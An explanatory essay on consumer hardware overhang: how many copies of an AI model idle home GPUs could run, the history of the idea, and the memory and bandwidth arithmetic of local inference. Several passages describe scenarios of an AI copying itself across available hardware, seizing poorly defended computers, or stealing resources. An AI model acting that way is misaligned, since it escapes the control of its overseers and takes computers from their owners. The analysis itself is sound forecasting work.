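# Hardware overhang in consumer computers and the rapid spread of AI software

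## What hardware overhang means

Hardware overhang is a situation in which there is already enough computing hardware to run many copies of a capable AI system when developers first write the software for it. AI forecasters use the idea to ask how quickly a new capability would spread. If the machines already exist, one working system can become thousands or millions about as fast as people can copy a file, because nobody has to build more hardware first. The consumer version concerns household machines such as gaming PCs, laptops, phones, tablets and consoles, many of which are unused for part of the day.

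A model that Meta released in August 2026 is a small-scale example of such an event. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model's download page, offers it as a 16.8-gigabyte file. The file fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which people buy to play games, and the model works without an internet connection. It writes and debugs code and uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. On an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, Meta measured an average of 233 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is far faster than anyone reads. The model ran at about 50 tokens per second on an Apple computer with an M5 Max chip. People who had bought a suitable card before the model existed could run it on the evening it came out.

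### Models, chips and how to count them

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, define training as the process by which a model learns from data while its developers repeatedly adjust the weights. During inference, the finished model takes an input and produces an output.

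Training a model takes far more chips than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, needed about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run. If these figures are close, the chips that trained GPT-4 could have run at least 1,250 copies of it as soon as training ended. A copy here means one running instance of a model doing one stream of work.

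Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model. If a model is open-weight, like Muse Glimmer, anyone may download that file. Many companies instead keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Those models cannot reach home computers, however many sit idle, unless someone leaks or steals the weights.

Engineers designed graphics chips, or GPUs, to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Neural networks happen to need much the same kind of calculation, so a computer bought for games can also be used for inference.

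The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Totals in FLOP/s are too large to read easily, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, expresses them as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing another chip's 8-bit speed by that figure gives its value in H100-equivalents, which is about 2.3 for Google's TPUv7. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million.

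The unit has two weaknesses here. It is based on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of those, particularly when a chip has to wait for data from memory. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also cover only chips made specially for AI, so they leave out household computers.

### The definition and its alternative

The standard definition comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does.

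AI Impacts contrasts this with a scenario in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful system then costs a great deal to build, and such systems stay rare until hardware gets cheaper. The two scenarios differ in how many copies of the software could run at first. If *H* is the hardware that people could use for AI and *r* is the amount that one copy needs, the number of possible copies is *H*/*r*. An overhang means that this number is already large when the software appears.

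A hardware overhang can become large just because the software is late. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, supposes that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. If the doubling takes two years, every decade of delay multiplies the number of copies of the software that could run by 32. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had developed the same idea more fully in 2010.

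Some people have argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems always need nearly all the world's computing hardware and no surplus can build up, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of AI. The page adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware.

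It makes two objections to the argument. First, an AI that occupied much of the world's hardware might itself discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand successors run in its place. Second, if training is what occupies the hardware, that hardware can run copies of the AI once training ends. The second objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the AI being good at research. It requires only that training take much more computing power than running a copy, as the figures for GPT-4 already show.

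### Four meanings of one word

Writers also use the word for other things. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found no consensus on its meaning and advised people to avoid it or define it each time. One commenter listed seven ways they used it themselves, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" make the breakthrough and the gap between the computing needed to build an AI and the computing needed to run it. Four meanings cover most uses, and it helps to name each one.

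AI Impacts defines hardware overhang as a situation in which the machines to run many copies of an AI system already exist. A commenter on its later post about the subject says this usage has become less common but defends the point behind it. They argue that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights running many copies of it.

Training overhang is the extent to which companies could quickly make their largest training runs larger. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training computation. Stein-Perlman thought this was the best candidate for an official meaning of "overhang". A commenter objected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term in *Superintelligence* to discuss how abruptly AI would take off, which has little to do with this meaning.

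Algorithmic overhang means that today's programs waste the hardware they run on. LessWrong's reference entry *Computing Overhang* defines overhang this way and takes its example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning problem became 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. Running modern chess programs on old computers is another way to measure the gain from better algorithms.

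The last meaning, which could be called brain parity, is that hardware fast enough for human-level AI already exists. People often judge what is fast enough by estimates of the brain's own speed. Stein-Perlman's friends gave this type of answer more than any other, but Stein-Perlman considers it useless because, with good enough methods, one could train a human-level AI on very little hardware. How much hardware is enough therefore depends on which methods are available. That seems right. A computer as fast as a brain also does nothing remarkable without the necessary software.

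Stein-Perlman also remarked that forecasts and decisions should depend on how much hardware companies are using and how much a company could use if it wanted, not on the world's total supply. This is plainly true for a company planning its next training run, but much less convincing for a model whose weights are public, because the owners of several million graphics cards can run it without asking the company that trained it.

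### Two test cases

The four meanings do more than label different things. The same event can push them in opposite directions.

| | Training stops, chip production continues | A new algorithm does a known task on a tenth of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Usually grows, but can shrink for home machines | Grows tenfold, or from nothing to a great deal |
| Training overhang | Grows | Stays the same, unless training gets cheaper too |
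| Algorithmic overhang | Stays the same, unless research continues | Shrinks |
| Brain parity | May become true | Stays the same |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If governments halted large training runs for two years and this growth continued, companies would come out of the pause with nine times the hardware, or nearly one order of magnitude of training overhang. A commenter under *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) gave a much larger figure, predicting that a three-year pause would bring three generations of Nvidia gaming cards, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. This is generous, since Nvidia has taken about two years to release each recent generation.

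The effect on the number of copies is smaller, because companies would use the extra hardware to train a larger model. By the rule of thumb in the comment on GPT-4, a model three times as large costs nine times as much to train and three times as much to run. With nine times the hardware, companies could then run only three times as many copies of the new model as they could of the old one before the pause. The number of copies that home computers could run might even fall, because households do not replace their computers fast enough to have nine times the computing power after two years, and a model three times as large may not fit on any of their graphics cards. A pause could therefore create a large training overhang but leave less of a hardware overhang in consumer machines.

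The new algorithm has almost the opposite effects. Suppose a model needs 170 gigabytes of memory and somebody finds a way to do the same work in 17. Data centres can now run about ten times as many copies. Home computers couldn't run the model before, because each one has to hold the whole model by itself, but now every graphics card with 24 gigabytes can run a copy. The discovery doesn't change the speed of any chip or companies' ability to enlarge their training runs. It does shrink the algorithmic overhang, because memory that the old method wasted can now hold more copies. Nobody can measure the size of this overhang beforehand, since it becomes visible only when someone finds a better method.

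### The search for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and summed up the result as "No." If overhangs were a normal feature of technology, there should be some historical examples. Heninger was concerned with training overhang, specifically the fear that a temporary ban on AI progress would be followed by a burst of catching up.

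Heninger looked through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies, most with their costs and output over time, and from 21 case studies of sudden progress. Heninger was looking for a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason and then grew rapidly back to its old path, driven by inputs that had kept improving during the halt.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. It rose steadily until 1939, when the war diverted industry. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and real progress resumed only in 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which had been developed for military aircraft. The first jet-powered record began two years of very fast gains, which stopped just short of the old trend. This case is still a weak guide, because few people cared much about the record. Even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars,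 and somebody might well have fitted a jet engine sooner in a field that mattered more.

Other candidates failed for different reasons. Optical cables show the expected shape almost perfectly, but progress halted for a reason internal to the technology, because the next step required three changes to work at once. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, but Heninger could find no usable data on costs, and Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. A later discussion of the post on LessWrong considered the US navy between the world wars, which may show something similar, though the navies of the other great powers do not.

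Heninger offers some explanations but labels them as speculative. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the strict guidelines that replaced the halt a year later left the field more regulated than before. A ban also drives away investors and talent, and they may not come back. Progress in the input may also slow if its main customer disappears, and AI is one of the main customers for GPUs.

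This applies only weakly to hardware overhang, which requires no ban or repeal, only software that arrives later than the machines. The point about customers has the opposite implication for consumer hardware. People buy phones and gaming PCs for reasons other than AI training, so the stock in homes would keep growing if training stopped, much as jet engines improved without help from motor racing. The search is good evidence against treating a rebound after a pause as the default, but it provides almost no evidence on whether millions of home computers could suddenly start running a new program.

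### The consumer version, stated exactly

Consumer hardware means computers that households and individuals own. It excludes office laptops and rented data-centre chips, even when the hardware is much the same.

Hardware is unused when running a model on it would not interfere with what its owner is doing. Examples include a console on standby, a PC switched off overnight, and a PC whose graphics chip is nearly idle while someone writes a letter. Unused hardware is not automatically available, because running a model uses electricity, and either the owner must agree to run it or an intruder must run it without permission.

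"Capable" is the hardest of the three words to define. Meta doesn't count Muse Glimmer, the model from August 2026, as frontier AI under its own definition, because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark, whose outputs Meta used to train it. If "capable" means able to write code and use tools, a consumer overhang has already happened, with little disruption. The stricter definition worth testing is that a capable system does work that, until its release, only a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) or a skilled person could do.

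With those meanings fixed, the number of copies that consumer machines could run is roughly

*N* = *M* × *f* × *u*

where *M* is the number of consumer machines, *f* is the share of them that can hold one copy and run it at a useful speed, and *u* is the share of the time for which those machines are unused. A consumer hardware overhang exists if *N* is already large, compared with the number of copies that data centres could run, on the day the software first appears. The last two factors are not independent, since the machines with the best graphics chips may also be the ones that their owners use hardest. And *f* can be zero: a billion idle phones run no copies at all of a model that is too big for any of them.

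## The argument and its premises

An overhang grows while the software is late, so the argument depends largely on whether hardware or software is limiting AI progress. Researchers debated this well before anyone wrote about an overhang.

### Hardware first or software first

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about one million instructions per second. Moravec blamed this for thirty years of slow progress. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

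Moravec expected human-level AI to make economic sense when the hardware for one cost about $1,000. He thought the biggest supercomputers would soon pass his estimate of the brain's power, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. He expected home computers to reach the necessary power before 2030. On this account, human-level AI arrives at about the time ordinary households can run it, so even a theory in which hardware is the limit can lead to a consumer overhang.

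In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one that any researcher had. If it was the typical one, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a toy model in which the price of computing halves every year. In it, a thousand researchers with workstations costing $100,000 a year each reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each could reach it in year 14 if so few people could make all the discoveries, which Moravec doubted.

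In the second case, the AI needs a machine that costs a hundred times a workstation budget, so the public has to wait between six and seven years for the price to fall far enough at Moravec's rate. Whether the same invention creates an overhang therefore depends on how much hardware its inventors used. Today's leading companies look much more like the ten researchers than the thousand.

Hanson also questioned whether computing power was the limit, since many AI researchers believed that their programs mainly lacked knowledge. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field and Moravec's adviser, went further. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s McCarthy thought existing computers were already good enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, almost every computer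 bought since then has added to the overhang.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) work out what each side of this dispute should expect. They begin with an argument they find in Moravec and others. It holds that computing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, an account of their talk, Sandberg (2010) adds that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would take over the work of improving AI and make it go much faster.

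The argument's weak step is from cheap hardware to software, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg reports that better hardware did help with chess, text processing and computer vision. But hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence had improved far less. One explanation is that discoveries have to come in sequence. Researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

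If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI on the largest computer they can afford and have little computing power left for further copies. The number of copies then grows only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, computers pass the necessary speed and keep improving for years before researchers get the software to work. They can then immediately run many copies, a faster copy, or a bigger version. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg adds that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

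A late but smooth arrival is easier to defend than a late and sudden one. One premise of the argument is that the software is missing until the day it is complete. If programs improve in small steps instead, people will use each weaker version on the hardware they have, and the last step will only replace a slightly worse system. Hardware could then be plentiful the whole time without causing a jump. Late software brings a sharp change only if the final step is big and the resulting program runs on hardware that has become cheap. The second condition may fail, because a method that took fifty years to find could still need an enormous computer.

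Sandberg considered the late and sharp case the more dangerous, since most societies would be unprepared and the first to succeed would have a strong advantage. One remedy was to work harder on software now. Another was to slow down the improvement of chips, though Sandberg doubted that anybody would want to. A third was to aim for brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a scanned brain, in the hope that hardware would be the limiting factor. If neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle instead, surplus computing power could still build up.

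### From one project's computers to everybody's

Later writers said more about what an AI could do with the surplus. Salamon (2011), in an abstract for a book on the subject, gave four reasons to expect fast progress after the first human-level AI, two of which concern hardware. A program can run faster on a faster machine, so if software is the bottleneck, the first such AI might think much faster than a human. Software can also be copied, so it needs to be designed successfully only once. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser developed the case in a chapter published in 2012. Muehlhauser then summarized it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which describes AIs copying themselves across the available hardware and soon outnumbering people.

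Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) fits hardware into a more general model of how fast an AI would improve. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the model as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more. Over a longer period, chips would also improve, and manufacturers might expand quickly if demand from AI pushed up prices. These and several other considerations led Bostrom to expect that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in somewhere between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

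Buying new hardware takes money and depends on supply, but the computers in people's homes have already been paid for. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early hint of this version of the argument in a 2008 exchange that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined an AI that "takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet" and might then keep other AIs out. He mentioned this in passing, in a list of things that could help one competitor beat the rest, and attached no numbers to it.

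Spare computing power spread across homes also has fewer uses than a surplus in one building. Sandberg listed more copies, faster copies and bigger versions as the uses of a surplus. A gaming PC can run its own copy of a model that fits on it, but it can't do much to speed up a copy in another house, because home internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Salamon's point about copying therefore applies to consumer hardware almost unchanged, while the point about speed mostly does not.

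### Five premises

The consumer version of the argument rests on five premises. If all five are true, the amount of work done by AI of a given ability could multiply within days or weeks of the software's release, before anyone has had time to build more chips. Any one premise could be false while the other four are true, and a weaker conclusion would then follow.

| Premise | What remains if only this premise is false |
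|---|---|
| A capable system fits on one consumer machine and runs there at a useful speed. | Data centres may still have an overhang. Home computers can only give people access to it, unless many of them can share one model. |
| Many such machines exist. | A few enthusiasts can run the system privately, but they add little to the total. |
| Those machines are idle most of the time. | Owners can still run the system if they value its work more than what they would otherwise do with the machine. |
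| The software can reach the machines, and get permission to run on them, quickly. | The same spread happens over months or years, which gives people time to respond. |
| The added capacity is large compared with what data centres already supply. | Many people have the system under their own control, but the total amount of AI work hardly changes. |

The first premise matters most. The other four can be partly true and still leave part of the conclusion standing, but if no home computer can hold the model, *f* is zero. (A model can sometimes spill over into slower memory, but then it may not run at a useful speed.)

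How many of the premises someone needs depends on what they are worried about. An economist who wants to know whether output will jump needs all five. Someone worried about criminals needs only that the model fits on some machines and that the weights get out, because a few thousand copies that no company can monitor or switch off might be enough to justify the worry. The fifth premise is then irrelevant, and the third largely so, since a criminal will readily use a computer to run the model instead of playing games.

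Moravec's exchange with Hanson includes a small example of the third and fourth premises. Moravec had sometimes run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over holidays when their users were away. Using the machines routinely to control a robot was impractical because people complained that their computers had slowed down. These were office machines within reach of one researcher, so permission was probably about as easy to get as it ever is, but Moravec could still count on the spare capacity only when the users were away.

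The first and fifth premises are also in tension. A smaller model, like the one that shrank from 170 gigabytes to 17, lets data centres run more copies too, so consumer machines gain relative to data centres only if the model now fits on computers that couldn't run it before. Anyone who argues for an overhang by pointing to ever smaller models therefore still has to show that households gain more from them than data centres do.

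### Counting the copies

The formula *N* = *M* × *f* × *u* gives the number of copies that consumer machines could run. Fewer will actually run, because not every owner will take part. Combining *M* and *f* into the number of suitable machines, and adding the owners' choice, gives:

copies running at once = machines able to hold the model × share of hours available × share of owners taking part

The first term covers the first two premises, and the second covers idleness. The third term covers the fourth premise and changes as more people install the software. If the software spreads without permission, this term is the share of machines it has infected. The fifth premise is a comparison between the result and the number of copies in data centres.

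Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose that 100 million home computers can hold a new model, that each is available for half the hours in a day, and that 2% of owners take part. Then

100,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1,000,000

copies are running at any moment, on average. Suppose also that data centres are running 20 million copies of the same model. Home computers then add 5% to the total, which few people would call an explosion. If every owner took part, the figure would be 50 million, and the world would have three and a half times as many copies as the data centres alone could provide.

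In this formula, the share of owners can affect the result more than the share of hours. If the share of hours is already one half, it can at most double, but the share of owners could rise fiftyfold from 2% or fall almost to zero. The share of owners also determines how sudden the change is. If one owner in a thousand were taking part after the first week, only 50,000 copies would be running, even though all the hardware had been there from the start.

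The formula is crude in other ways. It allows one copy per machine, though a good graphics card can run several streams of work at once. It counts a slow laptop the same as the fastest gaming PC, so a large number of copies may do only a modest amount of work. It also assumes that the people who take part have typical machines and habits. The first people to install a new model are more likely to be enthusiasts, who own better hardware and may be using it themselves.

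### Would anyone leave useful hardware unused?

Grace objected to Bostrom's account in the discussion under the reading guide. If a new human-level AI used very little hardware, its developers could buy a lot more cheaply. But hardware can partly make up for worse software, so Grace asked why they wouldn't already be using plenty of it. Developers will probably have tried every available source of improvement before they reach human level. According to another comment there, a hardware overhang is also a one-off event, since the surplus can be used up only once.

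*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, makes the same point more forcefully. It argues that any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could plausibly get. For an overhang to occur, researchers would have to "leave money on the table" for years, developing their system on primitive machines, and then scale it up just when it needed almost no further work. The essay also notes that many algorithms don't run much faster on more processors unless somebody finds a way to split them into parts that can run at the same time.

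This is a good objection to a scenario about one project, because a company that already uses all the hardware it can afford can't suddenly buy a thousand times more. It is much weaker against the consumer version of the argument.

The first is that no project can afford more than part of the world's hardware. Moravec told Hanson that all the money spent on AI over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Companies are far richer now, but by Epoch AI's estimates even OpenAI had access at the end of 2025 to only about an eighth as much computing power as Nvidia had sold in AI chips, not counting gaming PCs. Those PCs belong to other people, and their slow connections make them awkward for training a large model, so a developer has good reason not to use them for that. They become useful when the model is finished and each owner can run a separate copy. Separate copies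 also avoid much of the problem of splitting up an algorithm, provided that the work consists of many independent jobs.

The second reason is that hardware barely big enough to train a model can run a great many copies of it, as with GPT-4. In 1998, Moravec expected robot manufacturers to do the training on big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results into large numbers of cheaper machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on a similar surplus when it predicts that automated AI researchers would soon outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

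Others in the reading group also tried to rescue Bostrom's version. One commenter suggested that a human-level AI might gain access to new hardware by earning money or stealing it, but thought this would matter only to a tiny project, not to one with a government's budget. The difference between the two projects is smaller for home computers, since even a government project doesn't normally have access to its citizens' graphics cards. The same commenter wondered whether an AI below some level might be unable to use the extra resources at all, but admitted that somebody would then have to explain why the ability to use them would appear so suddenly.

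Part of Grace's objection still stands, and it applies to the first premise. If extra hardware makes an AI better, developers will keep using it to make their best models bigger or to let them work longer on each problem. The best model at any given time will then tend to need a data centre, because its developers will have used all the hardware that helps. Smaller models that can do the same things will reach home computers later. A consumer overhang in the strict sense requires an exception to this pattern, such as a new method that suddenly lets a small model do what only the largest could do before.

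## What today's AI models need in order to run on a home computer

If the best models usually need a data centre, the argument's first premise depends on how far models on home computers lag behind them. Memory mostly determines that gap. A language model must fit into memory that the graphics chip can reach quickly, and the chip must read the model's weights from that memory repeatedly as the model generates text. The chip's arithmetic speed, measured in FLOP/s, is seldom the limit when one person is using the model.

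### Fitting the model into memory

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bytes each weight takes. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes (16 bits) each, so a model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090.

Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group to stretch those values over the range the group needs. At half a byte per weight, the 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. The scaling factors add a little, so Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per weight, which gives about 17 gigabytes. Some formats save less because they keep part of the model at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*,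 reported that this 27-billion-weight model from Alibaba takes 55.6 gigabytes in full and 16.8 in a common 4-bit version.

A model loses little accuracy when compressed to 4 bits. In *Silicon Showdown*, a set of tests on Nvidia and Apple computers, Javat and Kazakov (2026) describe Nvidia's 4-bit format as slightly less accurate than a 16-bit one. They warn that compressing a model to about 2 bits makes its answers noticeably worse.

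The weights also have to share the memory with a cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI assumed a cache of about 7 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2 gigabytes for other software. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits on a 24-gigabyte card has about 27 billion weights, and the largest that fits on a 32-gigabyte card has about 40 billion.

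Long texts can raise a model's memory use beyond what the graphics card can hold. Models that reason at length before answering may write 20,000 tokens for one reply, which would raise Epoch's estimate for the cache to about 16 gigabytes. Together with 17 gigabytes of weights, that would exceed the memory of an RTX 5090.

Newer designs have largely removed this problem. According to Qwen, Alibaba's AI research team, its Qwen3.8-27B of August 2026 has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a cache that grows. For each token, each of those layers stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers. At one byte per number, the cache grows by

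16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 bytes per token.

A text of 8,000 tokens then needs about a quarter of a gigabyte instead of 7 gigabytes. The model's full context, the most text it can take into account at once, is 262,144 tokens and needs 8.6 gigabytes. A test by Hessling supports the arithmetic. He ran the previous version, which has the same layout, from a 19-gigabyte file with room for 65,536 tokens. By the formula, the cache should have taken 2.1 gigabytes. Total memory use on the card was 22.1 gigabytes, 1 gigabyte more than the file and cache combined.

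### Reading the weights for every token

To produce one token, an ordinary model uses every one of its weights, so the chip has to read all of them from memory. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 has a published memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, which limits a 16-gigabyte model to 1,792 / 16 = 112 tokens per second. The older RTX 4090 reads 1,008 gigabytes per second, so its limit for the same model is 63 tokens per second.

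*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) helps explain why arithmetic matters so little with an example. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 38 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, can produce about 90 tokens per second with it. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 13 trillion operations per second in total. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused. An Apple M4 Max, a laptop chip that reads 400 gigabytes per second, produces 10 or 11 tokens per second with the same model.

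Real speeds fall below the ceiling by varying amounts. Javat and Kazakov ran a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits on an RTX 5090. This model also takes about 16 gigabytes, so its ceiling is the same 112 tokens per second, and they measured 92. When they cut each weight to 4 bits, the ceiling rose fourfold but the speed rose only to 151, because some of the work for each token doesn't shrink with the weights. Hessling's 19-gigabyte file had a ceiling of 94 but ran at 55. It is reasonable to expect 65 to 90 tokens per second from the 32-billion-parameter model.

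### Getting more from each read

Some published speeds exceed the ceiling. Muse Glimmer takes up 16.8 gigabytes, so an RTX 5090 shouldn't run it faster than 107 tokens per second, yet Meta measured 233. This is possible only if one pass through the weights produces more than one token.

In speculative decoding, a much smaller model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. When the guesses are right, the computer reads the large model's weights only once for several tokens. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a Hugging Face download page for a 4-bit version of that model, lists the developer's figures of about 81 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and 156 with a 1.4-gigabyte helper model, with the same output. NVIDIA got 131 tokens per second from the same model by having it guess its own next tokens. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

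One pass through the weights can also serve several users or tasks at once. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) describes a home server with two RTX 5090s that runs eight streams on Qwen3.8-27B, each at 141 tokens per second. A well-equipped household can therefore run several copies of a model at once. Each stream needs its own cache, so fewer can run at once when the texts are long.

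With a mixture-of-experts model, the computer has fewer weights to read. The weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time. Zenn's *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports a speed of 214 tokens per second for the 3.6 version on that card. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the experts. It also makes the model somewhat less capable. In *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the newer ordinary model scores 52 on a general index of ability and the mixture-of-experts model scores 30, although part of the gap is due to age.

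A model that is slightly too big for the graphics card can spill over into the computer's main memory, but the connection to the card carries only 32 to 64 gigabytes per second. If 6 of a model's 38 gigabytes have to cross a 32-gigabyte-per-second link for every token, the transfer alone takes almost a fifth of a second. That limits the speed to about 5 tokens per second, compared with 47 if the whole model fitted on the card. Javat and Kazakov measured similar slowdowns, of over 90%. Apple's computers avoid the problem because their processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. An 80-billion-parameter model fits easily on a Mac with 96 gigabytes.

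### Why a trillion weights do not fit

At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes 500 gigabytes, about 16 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090. Stronger quantization can't make it fit, because each weight would have to take about a quarter of a bit, and even a weight with only two possible values takes a whole bit.

Models of this size are now common among the best open-weight ones. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, at 975 billion weights, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A Mac with 512 gigabytes, the most Apple offers, could barely hold Inkling's weights.

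Using only some of the experts at a time doesn't reduce the memory a model needs either. *The Desktop Frontier* (Ahmad Osman, 2026), a talk by the head of a company that sells local AI systems, gives the example of GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights per token. At 4 bits each, those 40 billion weights take up 20 gigabytes, which an RTX 5090 could read about 90 times per second. But the full 372 gigabytes must be in memory, which Osman says takes a specialised Nvidia workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards. Such a model can run in homes only if several machines each hold a part of it, which creates other problems.

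### How far consumer cards trail the frontier

The largest models don't fit on a home computer, but smaller ones keep getting better. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long it takes a model that fits on one gaming card to match the best model of any size. They set the size limit at 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was the top card and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. They picked the strongest open-weight models below the limit from public leaderboards. For each benchmark, they fitted one trend line to these models' best scores and another to the best scores overall, then measured the lag as the average time between the two lines.

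| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard multiple-choice questions in science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, the Korean company LG released a model with 32 billion weights that scored 74%.

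Somala and Emberson concluded that the lag was 6 to 12 months, but noted that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since tuning a model to people's preferences is harder than tuning it to a fixed list of questions. Even there, though, the small models were catching up. The four results are not fully independent, because the index includes both multiple-choice tests. Some assumptions may also make the small models look worse than they otherwise would. For example, the comparison left out models that spill over into main memory and required mixture-of-experts models to fit entirely on the graphics card.

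Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the strong policy conclusion that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. It also describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. The comparison doesn't support that second claim, because it uses a graphics card that costs up to $2,500, and far fewer people own one.

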